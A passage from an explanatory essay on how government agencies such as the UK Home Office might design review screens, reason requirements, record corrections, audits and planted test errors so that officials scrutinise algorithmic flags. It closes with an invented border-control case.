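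Privacy International argues that this pushes officials with targets and backlogs towards accepting recommendations. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject any they think inappropriate, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because a caseworker must still enter it in another system.

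The extra step weakens Privacy International's argument somewhat, because a tired caseworker might find it easier to reject if accepting leads to more work later. But a caseworker can enter an action in a second system without reconsidering whether it is right, whereas writing an explanation takes some thought. The longer time for changing rejections may also have an innocent purpose, for instance if an accepted case moves on to someone else, though the Home Office has not publicly given that reason.

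The regulator, the ICO, accepted the Home Office's description in its *Decision notice* (2024). It was ruling on a different question, and agreed that the department could keep parts of the tool's user guides secret because migrants might use the details to evade enforcement. The ICO was not asked to measure how carefully caseworkers review recommendations.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC is for. Privacy International points to training materials that mention bail conditions, deportations and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The Home Office replies that IPIC recommends which case to act on next, not whether to grant an application or bail, and the ICO found no wider use.

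In August 2025 Privacy International formally complained to the ICO, asking for an order to stop the Home Office using personal data in IPIC and in a second tool, which recommends whether migrants on bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag (*PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*). The Home Office used the tagging tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. The ICO does not seem to have announced an outcome by early December 2026.

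The unequal form plausibly makes caseworkers accept more recommendations, but nobody outside the Home Office knows how many more. The department could publish how many recommendations staff accept, and how many of those later proved wrong, without helping migrants evade the rules.

### Equal demands for reasons

The obvious remedy is to require a reason for following a flag as well as for overriding it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. Experiments support this only indirectly. In some research, making people answer for their decisions has reduced automation bias, but no study of officials has compared demanding equal justification for both choices with demanding more for one.

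Requiring a reason for every decision would soon produce boilerplate that nobody learns from. An official who handles 60 flags a day, nearly all undisputed, will paste "agree with system" for nearly all of them. It makes more sense to require a reason only when a document contradicts the flag, whether the official follows the flag or overrides it. If that happens with three of the 60 flags, she writes three short notes, and following the flag is no longer quicker than overriding it.

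The form should also go beyond a general justification and ask, "What did you check that the system had not already used?" The officer in Reno explained his reasoning fluently on camera, but all of his evidence rested on one resemblance. He could have answered the form's question by saying that the state had confirmed both licences, and a supervisor who read that might have questioned keeping Killinger in handcuffs.

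### A default that does little harm

Britain's new law on automated decisions relies heavily on people objecting. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* reports that the ICO's draft guidance, opened for consultation in March 2026, describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* says that human review of a challenge "cannot be tokenistic" and that reviewers must be able to influence the outcome. But a successful challenge comes too late for someone who has already lost a week's rent or been sent home on the next flight, so the agency has to decide what happens while a challenge is pending.

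The default should be the temporary state that does less harm if it is wrong and that the agency can reverse more easily. HMRC moved to such a default when it began paying families for at least a month while they answered its letters. The evidence comes from cases and arithmetic, but it is strong because a month's payments cost so little compared with the savings.

A harmless default isn't always available. The Home Office plans to use software from 2027 that estimates asylum seekers' ages from their faces. "In cases of uncertainty", a spokesperson said in *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*, officials will treat people as children until a further assessment. That is sensible, since an adult detention centre can do a child lasting harm, but it may also place an adult among children, so the further assessment needs a deadline. The default also depends on what the software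 displays. If it shows "24" with no range, an officer may not realise that the case is uncertain and so may not apply the default.

### Correcting the record as well as the decision

If an official overrides a wrong flag but nobody corrects the record, the same person will be flagged again on their next trip. Leo Garcia Venegas had to prove his identity or status three times, even though officers had confirmed his citizenship the first time.

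ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes how British border staff went a year without a dedicated way to report watchlist errors. A dedicated team had corrected errors in real time until the Home Office introduced a new watchlist system, Helios, in October 2024. Under Helios, staff could not amend a record and had to report errors to whoever owned the original data. Managers also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the incorrect record. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them.

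A temporary reporting system opened in October 2025. By March 2026, officers had used it to report more than 6,500 problems, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. If each removal answered a separate report, at least three-quarters of the reports were right. The true share is uncertain because several officers may have reported the same record, but the figures are good evidence that frontline staff notice wrong records and will report them when they can.

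An override button should also send a correction request, with the traveller's details and the evidence attached, to someone who can change the record. The official and the traveller should both hear the result.

### Protecting overrides in good faith

Even a careful official will sometimes override a flag that was right. At the invented venue with the watchlist, about 1% of flagged visitors with a confirmed licence in another name were on the list. An officer who released 100 such people would make the best possible decision each time, yet on average one of them would be on the list. If her force disciplined her for that release, she and her colleagues would learn to detain all such visitors, even though about 99% of them are not on the list.

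An agency can prevent this by judging an override on what the official knew and did at the time. It should not discipline her if she made the check the screen named (for example, phoning the register), recorded the result honestly and had no personal interest in the case. The same protection should cover an official who made that check and reasonably followed a flag that proved wrong.

The argument for protecting staff who override the system rests on cases where incentives pushed them to follow it, such as NaviHealth's targets for staying close to its software's predictions. Written protection may achieve little if staff don't believe in it. An agency could make it more credible by publishing a few anonymized cases in which an override turned out badly and nobody was punished.

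### Auditing agreement as well as disagreement

Agencies tend to cite staff discretion as proof that a system is safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found this in all ten documents it examined about controversial risk-assessment tools in the United States. Allegheny County, for example, expected its child-welfare software to have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their discretion. Staff on the county's hotline caught many wrong scores, but a mistaken flag may still have doubled the odds of an investigation. The county could have learned this only by auditing the flags that staff followed.

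Reviewing overrides alone gives a misleading picture. Suppose that staff follow 900 flags and override 100. An auditor checks every override but only one in ten of the flags that staff followed:

| Staff decision | Number | Wrong decisions found | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode the flag | 100 | 20 of 100 checked | 20 |
| Followed the flag | 900 | 9 of 90 checked | 90 |

Staff wrongly followed more than four times as many flags as they wrongly overrode, and 80 of their 100 overrides spared someone a wrong decision. An agency that saw only the first row would instead conclude that staff override too readily, because one override in five was a mistake.

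The auditor has to find out what was true, for example by phoning the office that issued a document, because rereading the screen would only show the same flag. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Home Office said it checks IPIC once a year by taking a random sample of data from a rule or feature. Such a check could expose a faulty rule, but it would not necessarily reveal a caseworker who accepted recommendations without opening the file.

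Some cases never reach an official. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services with the same title as the study of language-model overseers, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If a system sends staff only low-confidence results, nobody sees its confident mistakes. The paper's experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe any reviewers, but the logic is sound, so an audit sample should include cases that the system settled without staff.

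### Planted test errors

Audits find mistakes months later. An agency could learn sooner by planting flags it knows are wrong and seeing whether staff catch them. Airports already do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

When a flag conflicts with a document, the case for planting errors rests mostly on reasoning. If one flag in 100 is wrong and an officer sees ten a week, she will meet a wrong one about every ten weeks, which gives her little practice at spotting them. Face-matching experiments suggest that people become more ready to accept a match when mismatches are rare. Planted errors would make wrong flags less rare, but too many could make staff suspicious of correct flags.

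A test must never harm or inconvenience a real person. The agency could use invented applicants in an office that works from files, or ask a colleague to play the traveller at a border desk. It should tell staff that tests take place and reveal each one as soon as the official has decided. Half of the tests should pair a correct flag with a forged or irrelevant document, because otherwise staff could pass every time by believing the document.

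The results are more useful for judging a screen than an officer. An officer who catches 9 of 12 planted errors in a year scores 75%, but her underlying rate could easily be between 47% and 91%. If 100 officers together catch 900 of 1,200, the plausible range for the group is about 72% to 77%, which is precise enough to show whether a new layout has made a large difference.

### An invented case at a border desk

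Ines Duarte, a nurse, lands at an airport on the evening of 8 September 2026. Officer Brandt examines her passport, decides that it is genuine and that Duarte is its holder, and records this before any flag appears. The screen then asks whether the traveller has anything that shows her right to enter. Duarte produces a work visa and a letter from an immigration tribunal that cancels an entry ban. Brandt notes both, and the screen changes:

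| Line on the screen | What Brandt sees |
|---|---|
| Flag | Possible entry ban. This is a reason to check, not a decision. |
| Is this the same person? | Very likely. Passport number and fingerprints agree with the record. |
| Is the record current and complete? | Doubtful. Last change: 12 March 2025. Tribunal decisions sometimes reach this list late. |
| Does the rule apply? | Only if the ban is still in force. A tribunal can cancel it. |
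| How often are these flags right? | 312 of the last 400 that we followed up. Where the tribunal confirmed a letter cancelling the ban: 1 of 45. |
| Evidence against the flag | Tribunal letter, not yet confirmed. A consulate issued a work visa on 20 July 2026, after the ban began. |
| Check that would settle it | Ring the tribunal's night desk on the number in our directory. Ask whether decision T-4471 cancelled this ban. Usual wait: 10 minutes. |
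| Until you have an answer | The traveller waits in the lounge and keeps her phone. After two hours, admit her for seven days while we check. |
| Your decision | Follow the flag, or accept the document. Give a reason for either. |

The phone number comes from the agency's directory because a forger could print an accomplice's number on the letter. The visa is useful evidence but not proof, since the consulate may have overlooked the ban. The two-hour limit suits a ban for overstaying. If the ban followed a violent crime, the agency might reasonably make her wait longer.

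Brandt rings the tribunal, and the system keeps this log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 21:42 | First assessment, before the flag: passport genuine, traveller is its holder |
| 21:44 | Documents offered: work visa; tribunal letter of 3 September 2025 cancelling the ban |
| 21:45 | Flag shown: entry ban, record last changed 12 March 2025 |
| 21:47 | Check: rang the tribunal on the directory number |
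| 21:57 | Result: clerk confirmed the decision number, name, date of birth and cancellation |
| 21:58 | Decision: accepted the document. Reason: the record predates the cancellation |
| 21:59 | Correction request sent to the owner of the ban list, with the letter attached |
| 10 September | Owner removed the ban. Flag counted as wrong; traveller and officer informed |

Duarte has lost about a quarter of an hour. If the clerk had found no such decision, the same screen would have given Brandt good grounds to follow the flag, and the log would have recorded why. Either way, the result is added to the overall count of how often these flags are right. Because the tribunal confirmed Duarte's letter, her case is also added to the count for confirmed letters, so the next officer will have slightly better information.

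### When staff should not override alone

Brandt can safely make this decision herself because the tribunal has confirmed the letter and a mistake would be fairly easy to correct. When an officer has a match to a murder suspect and a card that nobody has confirmed, a second person should have to agree to release the man, because someone may die if the officer is wrong. The same applies when an official knows the person, when an override releases a large payment that the agency could not recover, or when the only ground for an override is that two faces look different to the official. Officials in Telangana worried, with some reason, that discretion would invite bribes, and a second signature makes a bribe harder to arrange.

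Two people who look at the same pair of photographs could satisfy the EU's AI Act, but the second person must add something to the first person's review. An agency should have the second person make or verify an independent check, and the log should record which check it was.

Approval rules should cover decisions that agree with the system as well as those that disagree, unlike the rule on Allegheny County's hotline, which covered only disagreement. An officer who wants to jail someone whose licence the register has confirmed should need a second person's approval at least as much as an officer who wants to let him go. If nobody is available to approve either decision, the default should apply, with a time limit, so that an innocent person isn't held overnight because nobody answered the phone.
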